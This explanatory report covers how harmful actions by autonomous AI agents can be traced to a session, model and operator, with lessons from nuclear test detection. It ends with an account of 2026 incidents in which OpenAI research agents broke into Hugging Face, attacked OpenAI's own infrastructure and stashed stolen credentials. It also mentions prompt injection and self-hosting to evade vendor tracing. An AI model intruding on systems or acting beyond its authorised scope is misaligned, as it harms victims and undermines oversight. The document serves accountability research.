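# Tracing harmful actions by autonomous AI agents to the system or operator responsible, with lessons from nuclear test detection

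## What does attributing an action to an AI agent involve?

Attributing an action to an AI agent means establishing which agent took it, which AI model drove the agent, and which person, organisation or state was responsible. This is usually needed after some harm, such as an intrusion into a company's network or the loss of a database, when the traces suggest that software acted with little human direction. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) treats attribution as a security problem in its own right and defines it narrowly, as determining the operator who deployed the agent behind an observed interaction. An investigator may also need to establish other facts, some of them usually before the operator can be identified.

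An agent is a system in which an AI model plans and takes actions through tools such as a browser, a shell (a command line for controlling a computer) or an email account. The model itself only turns input into output, mostly text. The code around the model, which *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) calls scaffolding, assembles the model's input, passes its output to the tools and brings back the results. The developer is the organisation that trained the model. The vendor hosts the model on its own computers and sells access to it. Developer and vendor are often the same company, but firms such as OpenRouter and Fireworks AI serve models that others trained. The operator is the person or organisation that sets the agent running and controls its task and tools. Operators hold accounts with vendors, and a vendor logs each call to the model under the account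 that made it. A session is one continuous run of an agent in those logs.

### An invented case

Suppose a bicycle shop wants to keep its prices in line with the market. The owner rents a machine from a cloud provider, installs an agent on it and tells the agent to track the prices of 4,000 parts on a wholesaler's website. The shop is the operator. The company that trained the model also hosts it, so it is both developer and vendor. The agent first looks up prices page by page. After an hour, the model writes a short program to fetch them all, and the agent starts it. Because of a fault, the program retries immediately and without limit whenever the wholesaler's server returns an error. The server slows down and returns more errors, which trigger more requests, and by noon it no longer responds to any user.

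The wholesaler's technicians find millions of requests from a few internet addresses, all of which belong to the cloud provider. The provider rents out the machine but is neither the vendor nor the operator. The traffic doesn't identify the shop or the model, and because an ordinary program sent the requests, they may show no sign of AI. Chocron and colleagues mention a similar case, in which a misconfigured price-monitoring agent overwhelms another company's interface. That company also has the offending traffic but no link to the account behind it.

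### Six questions

To get from those addresses to a responsible party, an investigator has to answer six questions:

1. Did something harmful happen?
2. Was an AI agent behind it?
3. Which session was it?
4. Which model drove the agent?
5. Whose account was it?
6. Who is answerable?

Investigators also have to check what caused the outage, since a server can fail because of a holiday rush or a bad update by the wholesaler's own staff. Herbert Lin writes in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, a 2016 essay for the Hoover Institution, that investigators must first establish that a system behaved errantly, and then whether the cause was an accident or foul play. In one of his examples, an employee's spreadsheet disappears, and network records show that his supervisor's computer deleted it. The records are accurate, but they don't establish who was responsible, because the supervisor may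 have forgotten deleting the file, she may be lying, someone may have tricked her, or someone else may have used her computer.

Even when the wholesaler is sure that the flood of requests was real and came from outside, it cannot tell whether an agent caused it, because a person's badly written script could have produced the same requests. Chocron and colleagues point out that agents act through many of the same accounts and networks as people do, and leave many of the same kinds of metadata. In the bicycle shop's case, the proof that an agent was involved is on the rented machine and in the vendor's logs. Investigators might therefore identify the shop first, through the cloud provider's customer records, and learn about the agent from the shop's owner. They need not answer the six questions in order, but answering one does not settle the later ones.

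Investigators can know that an agent took an action without knowing which agent it was. A large vendor may have millions of sessions running at once, and one task can start several agents and sessions. When Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed in July 2026 that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems, it did not know whose agent it was, and OpenAI announced five days later that its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

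The session, the model and the account are separate questions because an investigator won't always find them together. A session in a vendor's log comes with a model and an account attached, but an investigator might recognise a model from the way it writes without having found any session. That narrows the suspects to everyone who uses that model. An agent can also call more than one model. Chocron and colleagues cite a lone operator who combined Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to compromise several Mexican government bodies, so a session at one vendor would have covered only part of the operation.

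Tracing an action to an account does not establish who used the account, a point Lin makes about internet addresses. Investigators can subpoena an internet provider to learn which subscriber used an address at a given time, but the provider may have kept the relevant log only briefly, or may share one address among many customers. Even if the provider can name the subscriber, someone else may have been at the keyboard. Vendor accounts have the same problem, since a thief can use someone else's access key.

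The question of who is answerable has more than one correct answer, as Lin shows with a hypothetical attack on a US Department of Defense computer in San Francisco. The traffic comes from a machine in Arkansas that belongs to Karen, who is 84. George, who is in Greece, has taken control of it. He is a Chinese citizen and a member of a Russian crime group. The group's leader is a close friend of a senior Russian security officer, who had recently complained over dinner about activity at the San Francisco site. Lin distinguishes attribution to a machine, to the person who started the intrusion, and to the party ultimately responsible, and he argues that the right one to look for depends on what the decision-maker wants to do. The wholesaler would only need to identify the session to get the flood stopped, because the vendor could suspend it, but a claim for damages would require identifying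 a person or a company.

With AI agents, there are more candidates for responsibility. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes a chain from the developer through the operator who configures the agent, the user who gives it a request, the agent's own steps and its tools to the final action, and finds that no link is obviously responsible. Attackers can exploit this by designing an operation to spread responsibility as widely as possible. The case studies in *Agents of Chaos* (2026) show that other people could also get agents to act against their nominal owners, for example by destroying files or exhausting resources in endless loops. So identifying the bicycle shop would not be enough to establish who or what was responsible. The owner may have set no limit on requests, the model may have written bad code on a sound instruction, or a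 rival may have planted text on a web page that redirected the agent (an attack known as prompt injection). How the law divides the blame among them is a separate problem.

### Who holds the evidence

No single party in the bicycle case can answer all six questions from its own records.

| Party | What it can see | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Victim (the wholesaler) | The requests, their source addresses and times, the damage | The vendor, the session, the account |
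| Vendor | The model's inputs and outputs, with times, session and account | The program running, the requests it sent, the outage |
| Operator (the shop) | The task, the tools, the machine where the program ran | The inside of the model, the wholesaler's losses |

Chocron and colleagues use the term "observability gap" for the difference between what outsiders see and what the vendor sees. The vendor sees only what passes into or out of its own service. In its logs, the harmful step would appear as a request for a program that fetches prices, followed by the program, and many harmless sessions contain something similar. Unless the agent passed the server's error messages back to the model, the vendor would have no sign that anything had gone wrong. The wholesaler could describe the flood in detail and still give the vendor nothing to search for. Chocron and colleagues propose using a canary,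 which is distinctive content placed where the agent will read it, so that the vendor can search for it later.

The operator sits between the two and could in principle join their records, but is also the suspect. A careless operator may not know that anything happened, and a malicious one can delete the records or filter what reaches the model. Chocron and colleagues therefore design their method assuming that the operator will not help at all.

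This split becomes a bigger problem over time because AI companies delete logs. According to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic in 2025 kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it had detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some approved customers agreements to store nothing by default. A wholesaler that needed six weeks to identify the right vendor might ask for the log after it had been deleted.

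The division also affects what each party can establish about causes. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes a hypothetical financial firm whose agent starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product and then carries out an unauthorised transaction. The firm can compare its logs, prompts and tool records, and may find a planted instruction, but it cannot inspect the model. The model's provider can check whether someone poisoned the training data. An outside regulator sees only the harmful outputs and has to infer the cause from the agent's behaviour, with much lower confidence. To learn more, the regulator needs the provider's cooperation, and there is no standard procedure for obtaining it.

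Chocron and colleagues grant that human attackers create the same difficulty, and that existing methods, which combine platform records, financial trails and legal process, are sufficient for individual incidents. They worry about the volume of incidents, because agents act at machine speed and in large numbers, sometimes without anyone intending harm. Each investigation across several organisations needs separate permissions and faces its own delays.

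All of this assumes that there is a vendor. Some models are open-weight, which means the developer has published the trained parameters for anyone to download. If the bicycle shop used such a model through a hosting company, little would change, because the calls would still go through a vendor's systems under an account. If the shop ran the model on its own machines, no outside party would have logged the calls, and the developer would have no record of the run. Instead of tracing a session and an account, investigators would need to establish who controlled the machine, much as they would in any computer crime. Identifying the model would help them less, since anyone could have downloaded it.

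Chocron and colleagues exclude self-hosted agents from their scope and accept that an operator can escape vendor-based tracing by self-hosting. They expect most operators, including criminals, to stay with hosted models for convenience and capability. As an example, they cite a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code to run an espionage campaign against roughly thirty targets. Such cases are weak evidence about how common self-hosting is, because self-hosted agents leave no vendor logs that could reveal them.

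### The nuclear sequence

Governments have worked through a similar series of questions since the late 1940s, when the United States began to monitor the atmosphere for other countries' nuclear tests. The National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002) lists five steps for monitoring underground explosions. Monitors detect signals at separate sensors, group the signals that seem to share a source into an "event", estimate where and when it happened, judge what kind of event it was and, if it was a nuclear explosion, attribute it to a country.

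A glossary in the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), which takes its terms from a US intelligence estimate, separates the steps of investigating a suspected nuclear test by what each one proves. Detection establishes only that an event occurred at a given location. Identification establishes that the event was an explosion, but not whether it was nuclear. Characterization establishes that it was nuclear, and requires radioactive debris or a unique signature picked up by a satellite. Determining which state or actor was responsible is a further step.

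That last step can fail even when all the others succeed. If a country exploded a nuclear device on a ship or a plane, monitors would probably detect and locate the blast but might have trouble identifying the country responsible. The National Academy of Sciences also considers a country that designs a device and tests it on another's territory. The physical evidence would lead to the host country, and identifying the designer would most likely take intelligence work or the host's help. An AI agent's developer and operator are in roughly the same positions as the designer and the host, although either one may be easier to find.

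Nuclear monitoring is a useful comparison because monitors have eight decades of experience with faint signals and with states that had reasons to hide their tests, and because later disclosures have let them check some of their work. After the Soviet Union broke up and seismic archives from Central Asia became available, seismologists found 26 explosions at the Semipalatinsk test site that distant stations had missed, most of them smaller than a thousand tons of TNT. Monitors have also had to divide responsibilities. The CTBTO, the organisation in Vienna that runs the monitoring system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 (CTBT), detects and locates events. The treaty, which has not entered into force, leaves identification and attribution to the member states. The comparison is imperfect because physics determines much of what an explosion gives off, whereas an operator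 can swap an agent's model or rewrite its instructions, and far more people can run an agent than can test a bomb.

Two terms from nuclear test monitoring also apply to AI agents. A signature is a measurable trace that one kind of source tends to leave and others do not, such as the radioactive debris of a nuclear explosion. A discriminant is a measurement that tells two kinds of source apart. For example, explosions are especially efficient at producing P-waves, the fastest seismic waves, while earthquakes are better at producing the slower S-waves, so seismologists can compare the two waves to distinguish an explosion from an earthquake. The wholesaler would need a discriminant between programs written by an agent and programs written by a person, and its traffic records may not contain one.

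The detection threshold is the smallest event that a monitoring system can reliably detect. For nuclear tests, the National Research Council glossary expresses it as an explosive yield and reserves "high confidence" for systems that detect at least 90 percent of the events above it. An agent that sent the wholesaler ten unwanted requests an hour would probably stay below any threshold the wholesaler had set. False attribution means blaming someone who did not do it, or reporting an offence that did not happen. Accusing Karen of the attack on the San Francisco computer would be a false attribution, and so would calling a holiday rush an attack. A lower threshold catches more small offences but also picks up more innocent events that someone may mistake for offences.

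## How are secret nuclear explosions detected and traced?

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949 at Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan, and did not announce it. American forces detected the explosion from debris in the air. In a collection of declassified documents for the National Security Archive, Burr (2009) describes the surveillance network they had run routinely since that spring. Weather planes flew regular routes over the North Pacific, where winds would carry debris from the Soviet Union, and collected dust on filter paper. Technicians on the ground then measured the paper's radioactivity.

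On 3 September, a plane flying from Japan to Alaska brought back a filter paper that gave 85 counts per minute after three hours of exposure at 18,000 feet. In a later account in the CIA's internal journal, Doyle Northrup, the technical director of the Air Force's detection office, and Donald Rock wrote that the office had cut its alert threshold for aircraft filters from 100 counts to 50 only a month earlier. The paper would not have raised an alert under the old threshold, although a second one from the same flight soon gave 153. It was the system's 112th alert. Staff had traced the previous 111 to natural causes such as earthquakes, volcanic eruptions and changes in background radiation. They had also found that some planes kept coming back radioactive because they had flown too close to American tests in the Pacific.

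The staff had good reason to expect another false alarm, because a chart from the previous day's intelligence briefing gave 1951 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb and 1953 as the most likely. They sent out more planes and had technicians in Alaska measure how quickly the first paper's radioactivity was fading. The rate suggested fresh fission products. By 16 September, 92 special flights had collected more than 500 radioactive samples.

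Chemists at Tracerlab, a private contractor, and at the Los Alamos laboratory used the samples to date the explosion. When uranium or plutonium atoms split, they leave many radioactive isotopes (forms of an element that differ in mass), and each decays at its own rate. For example, half of any amount of cerium-141 decays in about 33 days, while cerium-144 takes about 285 days. An explosion makes both at once in a known ratio, R₀. The ratio of cerium-141 to cerium-144 then falls steadily. If chemists measure a ratio R, the time since the explosion is

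t = ln(R₀ / R) / (λ₁₄₁ − λ₁₄₄)

where λ is an isotope's decay rate, or ln 2 divided by its half-life. A ratio that has fallen to 70 percent of its starting value means that about 19 days have passed. If several pairs of isotopes give the same date, the source was probably an explosion, because a reactor makes fission products over weeks or months.

The Navy dated the explosion separately, using rainwater. Friedman, Lockhart and Blifford, in *Detecting the Soviet Bomb* (1996), recall that their laboratory collected it from aluminium roofs in Alaska and Washington and added a chemical that carried radioactive particles to the bottom of the tank. They had bought new roofs because scrubbing their own had not removed all the fallout from American tests. They concluded that the explosion had probably happened no earlier than 24 August, while the Air Force's office put it between 27 and 30 August.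 The Navy's chemists later separated plutonium from the Alaskan rain, and its isotopes indicated a bomb rather than a reactor accident.

The CIA's director first warned President Truman on 9 September, reporting "an abnormal radio-active contamination" in the North Pacific, according to Foreign Policy. A panel under Vannevar Bush, who had led American military research during the war, questioned the laboratories and British scientists, who had sampled the same air near Scotland. The panel considered other explanations and concluded that the evidence was consistent with a bomb test. Officials were discussing whether to wait for fuller analysis when they heard that a rumour of the test had reached the press, and Truman announced the test on 23 September. Three days earlier, as Burr notes, CIA analysts had produced another paper giving mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet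 bomb.

The debris showed that someone had exploded a plutonium bomb, and roughly when. Meteorologists traced the air masses backwards to find where, but could narrow the origin only to Asia, between the 35th and 170th meridians east, a span from western Russia to the Pacific. That was enough to identify the Soviet Union, because no other country in that area could plausibly have built a bomb. Analysts later found weak sound signals in the records of two stations and used them to place the explosion at Semipalatinsk.

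### Locating an underground explosion

The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty ended American, British and Soviet tests in the atmosphere, and China carried out the last known atmospheric test in 1980. Rock traps most of the debris from an underground test, so monitors depend mainly on seismic waves.

Analysts locate an event from the arrival times of its seismic waves. S-waves travel at about 60 percent of the speed of P-waves, so the gap between their arrivals grows with distance, and a single station can use it to estimate how far away the source is, as the CTBTO's *Seismic monitoring* page explains. If P-waves travel at 8 kilometres per second and S-waves at 4.8, a gap of 100 seconds puts the source 1,200 kilometres away. The source then lies roughly on a circle of that radius around the station, and circles from three stations cross near it. In practice, a computer starts with a guess at the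 event's latitude, longitude, depth and time, calculates when the waves should have reached each station, and adjusts the guess until the calculated times fit the recorded ones.

Before that, analysts have to decide which signals belong together, since a good station may record hundreds a day from different events. Waves also travel faster through some rocks than others, so analysts correct for this using past events whose positions they know. The result is an area, usually an ellipse, that probably contains the source. The National Research Council reported in 2012 that new models of the Earth's structure could locate small events in Eurasia to within 1,000 square kilometres, which is also the largest area that inspectors could search under the CTBT.

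Some seismic events are too deep to be explosions. *Identifying Seismic Events*, a 1988 chapter by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, notes that almost nobody had drilled deeper than 10 kilometres, and that the deepest nuclear explosions had been about 2.5 kilometres down. The chapter would still require high confidence that an event was below 15 kilometres before calling it an earthquake on depth alone, because depth is hard to measure. At distant stations, a deeper event that happened slightly later produces almost the same arrival times as a shallower one. Analysts can estimate depth better from the delay of the P-wave's echo off the Earth's surface, but they often can't identify the echo reliably. According to Bowers and Selby (2009), in *Forensic Seismology and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, depth ruled out an explosion for only about 15 percent of the events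 in the CTBTO's bulletin.

### Telling explosions from earthquakes

About 7,500 earthquakes a year reach magnitude 4, and about 59,000 reach magnitude 3. Seismologists distinguish explosions from earthquakes by how each moves the ground. An explosion pushes outwards on the surrounding rock, about equally in all directions, from a small cavity. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other along a much larger surface. The sliding produces stronger S-waves than an explosion does, and the larger source produces longer waves, including strong waves that travel along the Earth's surface.

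The traditional way to distinguish an explosion from an earthquake is to compare two magnitudes. Body-wave magnitude (mb) measures P-waves that have passed through the Earth's interior, at a period of about one second. Surface-wave magnitude (Ms) measures slower waves that travel along the surface, at a period of about 20 seconds. For the same mb, an explosion usually has a lower Ms than a shallow earthquake. For example, India's nuclear test of 11 May 1998 had an mb of 5.0 and an Ms of only 3.3, which put it outside the normal range for earthquakes.

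Surface waves from small explosions are weak, and other events can easily hide them. When Pakistan tested on 30 May 1998, waves from an earthquake in Afghanistan half an hour earlier obscured those from the explosion. An American earthquake catalogue listed surface waves from another event under the Indian test, and this misled several researchers. Below an mb of about 4.5, the values for explosions and earthquakes may overlap. The comparison failed to identify North Korea's first five tests as explosions.

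For smaller events, seismologists compare the strength of the P-waves and S-waves at stations within about 1,600 kilometres, using frequencies above two cycles per second. A high P/S ratio suggests an explosion. The ratio also depends on the rock between the source and the station, and in one case the strength of the P-waves varied twentyfold across a network in Kyrgyzstan. Seismologists therefore use past earthquakes to calibrate the ratio for each region and, where they can, average it over several stations.

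Bowers and Selby point out a deeper weakness, which is that seismologists don't fully understand why explosions produce S-waves at all. Confidence in the ratio comes from past tests, most of which took place at a few sites, and a state that wanted to cheat might choose different rock or a different depth. Early researchers expected, on theoretical grounds, that explosions would produce almost no horizontal shearing waves, but in the early 1960s they found that some produced strong ones. After that, they gave little weight to any theoretical way of telling explosions from earthquakes until someone had tested it on real ones.

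Seismic waves alone also cannot distinguish a nuclear explosion from a single chemical one. Mining and construction companies use about five million tons of explosives a year, and in the early 1990s some experts feared that their blasts would swamp the monitoring system. *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions* (Khalturin, Rautian and Richards, 1998) found that the number of detectable blasts was about a hundred times smaller than the tonnage suggested. Miners usually split a large charge into many small ones and fire them in sequence to break up the rock. This typically lowers the magnitude by 1.5 to 2 units, so the waves are 30 to 100 times smaller.

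### Estimating the yield

Once analysts believe that an event was an explosion, they can estimate its yield, the energy released, which they express in tons or kilotons (thousands of tons) of TNT. For hard rock in regions that carry P-waves well, such as eastern Kazakhstan, the National Research Council gives

mb = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

where Y is the yield in kilotons. Khalturin and colleagues cite the same formula for the main Soviet test site.

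This method can be checked against an explosion with a published yield. In September 1972 the Soviet Union set off a nuclear charge in a mining area on the Kola Peninsula. It was recorded by 47 stations and had a magnitude of 4.6, which gives an estimated yield of 10^((4.6 − 4.45) / 0.75), or about 1.6 kilotons. A list of Soviet explosions published in 1999 gives 2.1 kilotons, so the estimate is about a quarter too low.

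Analysts can make much larger errors by using the wrong formula for the region. Nevada carries P-waves less well, so the constant there is 4.05 instead of 4.45, and a magnitude of 4.6 would mean 5.4 kilotons. This regional difference caused a dispute in 1960. Soviet negotiators reported that 660 tons of chemical explosive in Central Asia had produced a signal as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion in Nevada would. The American physicist Albert Latter rejected the statement because the negotiators had given no details to confirm it. Khalturin and colleagues find the Soviet report understandable, given what seismologists now know about the two regions.

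Below magnitude 4, the National Research Council replaces 0.75 with 1.0, because the 0.75 comes from larger tests that engineers buried deeper as the yield rose. The choice matters more as events get smaller. At magnitude 3, the original formula gives a yield of about 12 tons and the revised one about 35.

### How much a state could hide

The CTBTO's plan for the International Monitoring System includes 321 stations. Of these, 170 are seismic, with 50 primary stations sending data continuously and 120 auxiliary stations supplying it on request. Another 11 listen for explosions underwater, 60 detect very low-frequency sound in the air, and 80 sample the air for radioactive particles. Half of the air-sampling stations also measure xenon. In a February 2026 statement about an alleged Chinese test in 2020, the CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, said that the system could detect nuclear explosions of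 about 500 tons or more (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*).

In many places, monitors can detect much smaller explosions. The National Research Council estimated that, in the areas that most concerned the United States, distant seismic stations could detect explosions as small as about 200 tons, and stations within 1,600 kilometres could detect explosions as small as about 20 tons. At known test sites, analysts can compare a new signal with recordings of earlier explosions. A 2020 report by Anna Péczeli and Bruce Goodwin of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, cited by Liang, suggests that this comparison could reveal explosions of a few tons or less.

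A state could try to stay below these thresholds by exploding a bomb in a large underground cavity, a method known as decoupling. In a tight hole, much of the bomb's energy melts and crushes the surrounding rock, producing strong seismic waves. In a large enough cavity, most of the energy raises the pressure of the gas instead, and the walls flex without breaking. The decoupling factor is how many times smaller the seismic signal becomes. With a factor of 70, a 1-kiloton explosion produces about the same signal as a 14-ton explosion in a tight hole.

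According to the National Research Council, the figure of 70 comes from one small American test. In 1966, engineers exploded a 380-ton device called Sterling in a Mississippi salt dome, inside a cavity left by an earlier and larger explosion, and seismologists calculated that the signal was weakened by a factor of about 72. The only larger test of this kind was in 1976, when the Soviet Union exploded 8 to 10 kilotons in a salt cavity at Azgir, in Kazakhstan. The cavity was 74 metres wide but still too small for the yield, and the signal was only 12 to 15 times weaker than normal. Stations as far away as Canada recorded it. The evidence for hard rock comes from chemical explosions of 10 tons or less, which gave factors of about 20 to 40.

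Experts generally agree that decoupling is impractical above 10 kilotons, although multiplying 500 tons by 70 suggests that a state could hide 35. Even 5 kilotons would require a spherical cavity about 73 metres across, some 900 metres underground. Such a cavity is easiest to make in salt. The cheapest method is to dissolve the salt with water, but the state must then dispose of at least seven times the cavity's volume in brine. North Korea has no known salt deposits, and the Russian, Chinese, Indian and Pakistani test sites do not have enough salt. Digging a large cavity in hard rock is more expensive and leaves rubble to hide, and xenon can escape through cracks.

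The state also couldn't be sure how well its cavity would work. Before Sterling, scientists had calculated a factor of 125, and later models that matched the Sterling result still predicted 50 to 65 for Azgir, roughly four times the real value. The National Research Council's seismologists thought that a cautious state cheating in hard rock should assume a factor of no more than 10 to 20 and keep the yield below 500 tons. They did not find hidden tests of 1 to 10 kilotons, with factors of 50 to 100, credible for the countries that most worried Washington, though they acknowledged that experts had disagreed about this for 50 years. The other method the National Research Council took seriously, apart from very small tests, was hiding a nuclear explosion among mine blasts.

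### Xenon and the North Korean tests

Xenon is more likely to escape from an underground explosion than any other radioactive material that could prove the explosion was nuclear. It is a noble gas, so it doesn't react with the rock, and it can seep to the surface hours or weeks later. Fission produces several radioactive forms of xenon, including xenon-135, which has a half-life of about nine hours, xenon-133 (about five days) and xenon-131m (about 12 days). Because these decay so quickly, monitors have at most a couple of months to find any.

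Nuclear reactors and medical isotope plants also release xenon, so monitors use isotope ratios to distinguish these sources from explosions. A reactor runs for months, during which longer-lived isotopes build up while xenon-135 keeps decaying. An explosion makes all the isotopes at once, so its fresh gas contains far more xenon-135 relative to xenon-133. Medical isotope plants are harder to rule out because they irradiate material for only a few days, which makes their xenon more like a bomb's. A ratio can also give the date of the fission, as with the cerium in 1949.

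To find out where the gas came from, meteorologists use weather records and a computer model to trace the winds backwards from the station that detected it. This gives a region of possible sources, often a very large one. They can also run the model forwards from a suspected test to see whether the gas would have reached the station at the right time. This method locates the source far less precisely than seismic data does, but if the two agree, they link the xenon to the explosion.

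North Korea carried out its first nuclear test on 9 October 2006. The yield was less than a kiloton, small enough that a large chemical explosion could have produced it. A week later, the US Director of National Intelligence announced that air samples collected on 11 October contained radioactive debris, which confirmed that the explosion had been nuclear. About two weeks after the test, a CTBTO station at Yellowknife in northern Canada detected xenon-133, and wind modelling showed that it could have come from North Korea.

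The second test, on 25 May 2009, was several times more powerful. Seismic stations recorded it easily, but none of the CTBTO's stations found xenon from it. This was only weak evidence against a nuclear explosion, since a well-sealed test may release no detectable gas. The US director said only that North Korea had "probably" carried out a nuclear explosion. The evidence for a nuclear test was the size of the explosion, its location at the same test site and North Korea's own announcement. To fake a nuclear test, North Korea would have had to pack a few thousand tons of chemical explosive into a tunnel and set it off all at once. The UN Security Council condemned the explosion as a nuclear test less than three weeks later.

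The third test took place in February 2013, and about 55 days later a station at Takasaki in Japan detected radioactive xenon. The short-lived forms had decayed by then, but the ratio of xenon-131m to xenon-133 was consistent with fission more than 50 days earlier, which fitted the date of the test.

### From a place to a state

The location of the North Korean tests was enough to show who was responsible, without isotope evidence. The explosions took place under North Korea's test site, and no other state could have dug a tunnel there and brought in a bomb unnoticed. Most underground tests have been attributed by location in the same way. Even an uncertainty of 1,000 square kilometres rarely matters unless the area crosses a border, because a state controls its territory and few states can build a nuclear weapon.

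An explosion's location doesn't identify the state responsible if it happened outside any state's territory. In 1979 an American Vela satellite recorded a double flash over the ocean south of Africa, and experts still disagree about its cause. Tracing an attack by an AI agent is more like that case than like tracing an explosion at a known test site. The internet addresses in the bicycle shop example led to a cloud provider with thousands of customers, any of whom could have rented the machine.

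A smuggled bomb would be even harder to trace. If terrorists exploded one in a port, investigators would know the location immediately but could learn almost nothing from it about who had supplied the weapon. They would have to use nuclear forensics to look for clues in the weapon's material.

SIPRI's *New Nuclear Forensics* (2018) describes several measurements that investigators could use. Uranium ore concentrate contains traces of lead and strontium whose isotope ratios vary with the geology of the mine. Analysts can also measure the uranium isotopes in single microscopic particles. Uranium-236 forms in reactors and hardly exists in nature, so more than a trace of it suggests that some of the uranium has been in a reactor. In plutonium, the mix of isotopes depends on the type of reactor and how long the fuel stayed in it. After an explosion, chemists can measure the fission products and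 the bomb's remaining fuel to work out how much of that fuel split. They then have to calculate what the material was like before the explosion, which adds uncertainty.

To trace a measurement to its source, analysts need something to compare it with, such as a sample from the same mine or reactor or reliable records of what it produced. Reference databases are meant to provide these comparisons, but their main weakness is that states keep the composition of their weapons material secret, and no international database contains it. Analysts can therefore rule out suspects more easily than they can identify one, particularly if someone has mixed material from several plants. Even an exact match would only show where the material was made, not whether a government handed it over or a thief took it. In *Deterring State Sponsorship of Nuclear Terrorism*, Levi considers both possibilities and looks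 for ways to encourage states to guard their material better as well as to discourage them from giving it away.

### Would the sponsor be found?

Lieber and Press (2013), in *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, argue that the victim of a nuclear terrorist attack could probably identify the state that sponsored it without much help from forensics. A state would only use terrorists for such an attack if it expected to stay anonymous, so Lieber and Press examined how often investigators had identified the groups behind ordinary terrorist attacks. Leah (2013), summarising their data in *Article Review 25*, reports that researchers had identified the attackers in only 40 to 45 percent of all cases. The rate rose with the number of deaths and was 73 percent for high-casualty attacks, according to the Belfer Center's summary of the article, *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons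 to Terrorists*. It was 97 percent for attacks that killed ten or more people in the United States or on the territory of a major American ally.

After identifying the terrorist group, investigators would still have to identify the state behind it. Lieber and Press think this would be easy, because few countries sponsor terrorism and few groups have more than one sponsor. By their count, Pakistan was the only sponsor of terrorism that had nuclear weapons or enough material to make them. They also doubt that the victim would wait for proof. In one of their examples, repeated in Wilson Quarterly's *Who's Afraid of Nuclear Terrorism*, Hezbollah bombs Israel and Israel suspects Iran supplied the weapons. Lieber and Press find it hard to imagine that lingering doubts would stop Israel from retaliating harshly. They want officials to talk more about their ability to trace an attack, because a state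 that expects to be caught will not take the risk.

The 97 percent figure is good evidence that investigators would identify the group behind an attack, but weaker evidence that they would identify its sponsor. The figure comes from ordinary attacks, many by groups that wanted the credit, while a state that gave away a nuclear weapon would have strong reasons to hide its role. The argument about sponsors depends mostly on the short list of suspects. A short list also let Washington name the Soviet Union in 1949, when the winds pointed only to somewhere in Asia. For most attacks by AI agents, investigators have no such list, because anyone with an account or a downloaded model could be the operator.

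Critics also questioned whether a state would have to be involved. Leah, who found the article persuasive overall, objected that it assumes the material would come from a government and not from an individual such as A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani scientist who sold nuclear technology abroad. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Study Downplays Threat of “Nuclear Handoff,” But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (2013) distinguished the deliberate transfer that Lieber and Press consider from the wider danger of nuclear terrorism. Fear of retaliation might stop a government from handing over a bomb, but it wouldn't stop a thief or a corrupt official it had failed to control. A short list of suspects would then be dangerous. If Pakistan were the only name on it, a victim that did not wait for proof might retaliate against Pakistan even if the material had been stolen from somewhere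 else.

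## How were the agent incidents of 2026 traced to their source?

In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training or testing broke into Hugging Face, turned a nearly abandoned German wiki into a message board and tried to hack public data services. Investigators identified the agents in two ways. After the Hugging Face intrusion, Hugging Face and OpenAI compared their private records. In most of the other cases, outside researchers pieced together traces that the agents had left in public, and OpenAI later acknowledged some of the incidents.

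### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an intrusion that began with a malicious dataset and spread through several of the company's internal clusters over a weekend. Staff first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events with commercial AI models, but the vendors' safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. They then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines. Within hours they had a timeline, a list of the credentials the intruder had touched and a way to tell real damage from decoys.

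The log showed that the intrusion was real and that an agent system had carried it out. Many thousands of actions had come from a swarm of short-lived sandboxes (isolated computing environments), and the software looked like a tool for security research. Hugging Face could not tell which model the agent system used, but suggested either a hosted model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open-weight model without restrictions. Both guesses were wrong, because the main model involved was an unreleased research model whose developer had switched off some of its safeguards for a test.

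According to OpenAI's August technical report, the company contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as an ordinary customer, to ask whether the intruder had reached any of its data. Two days later, an OpenAI monitoring tool detected unusual calls to identity systems, and staff linked them to a run of ExploitGym, a test of how well models find and use security flaws. The agents that triggered the alert were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, and those actions had played no part in the Hugging Face intrusion, so nothing about the alert suggested Hugging Face. OpenAI discovered its link to that intrusion while investigating the attack on its own infrastructure.

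The link was a storage account on an outside platform that OpenAI calls Organization 1. Agents had used the account from 9 to 13 July to store credentials, results and attack code. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files and contacted the company. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own incident response. Hugging Face had also found the same account and the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory server, which supplied software packages to agents in the research environment.

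OpenAI says the matching credentials make it "possible" that the two companies were investigating the same incident. On 10 July an agent had found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset. OpenAI's caution is reasonable because, if the two matching credentials came from that dataset, someone else could have found and used them.

The hostname linked the intrusion to OpenAI but did not prove that OpenAI was responsible. Intruders often use servers they have compromised at one company to attack another, so OpenAI could have been another victim. In a sense it was, because its own agents had also compromised Artifactory.

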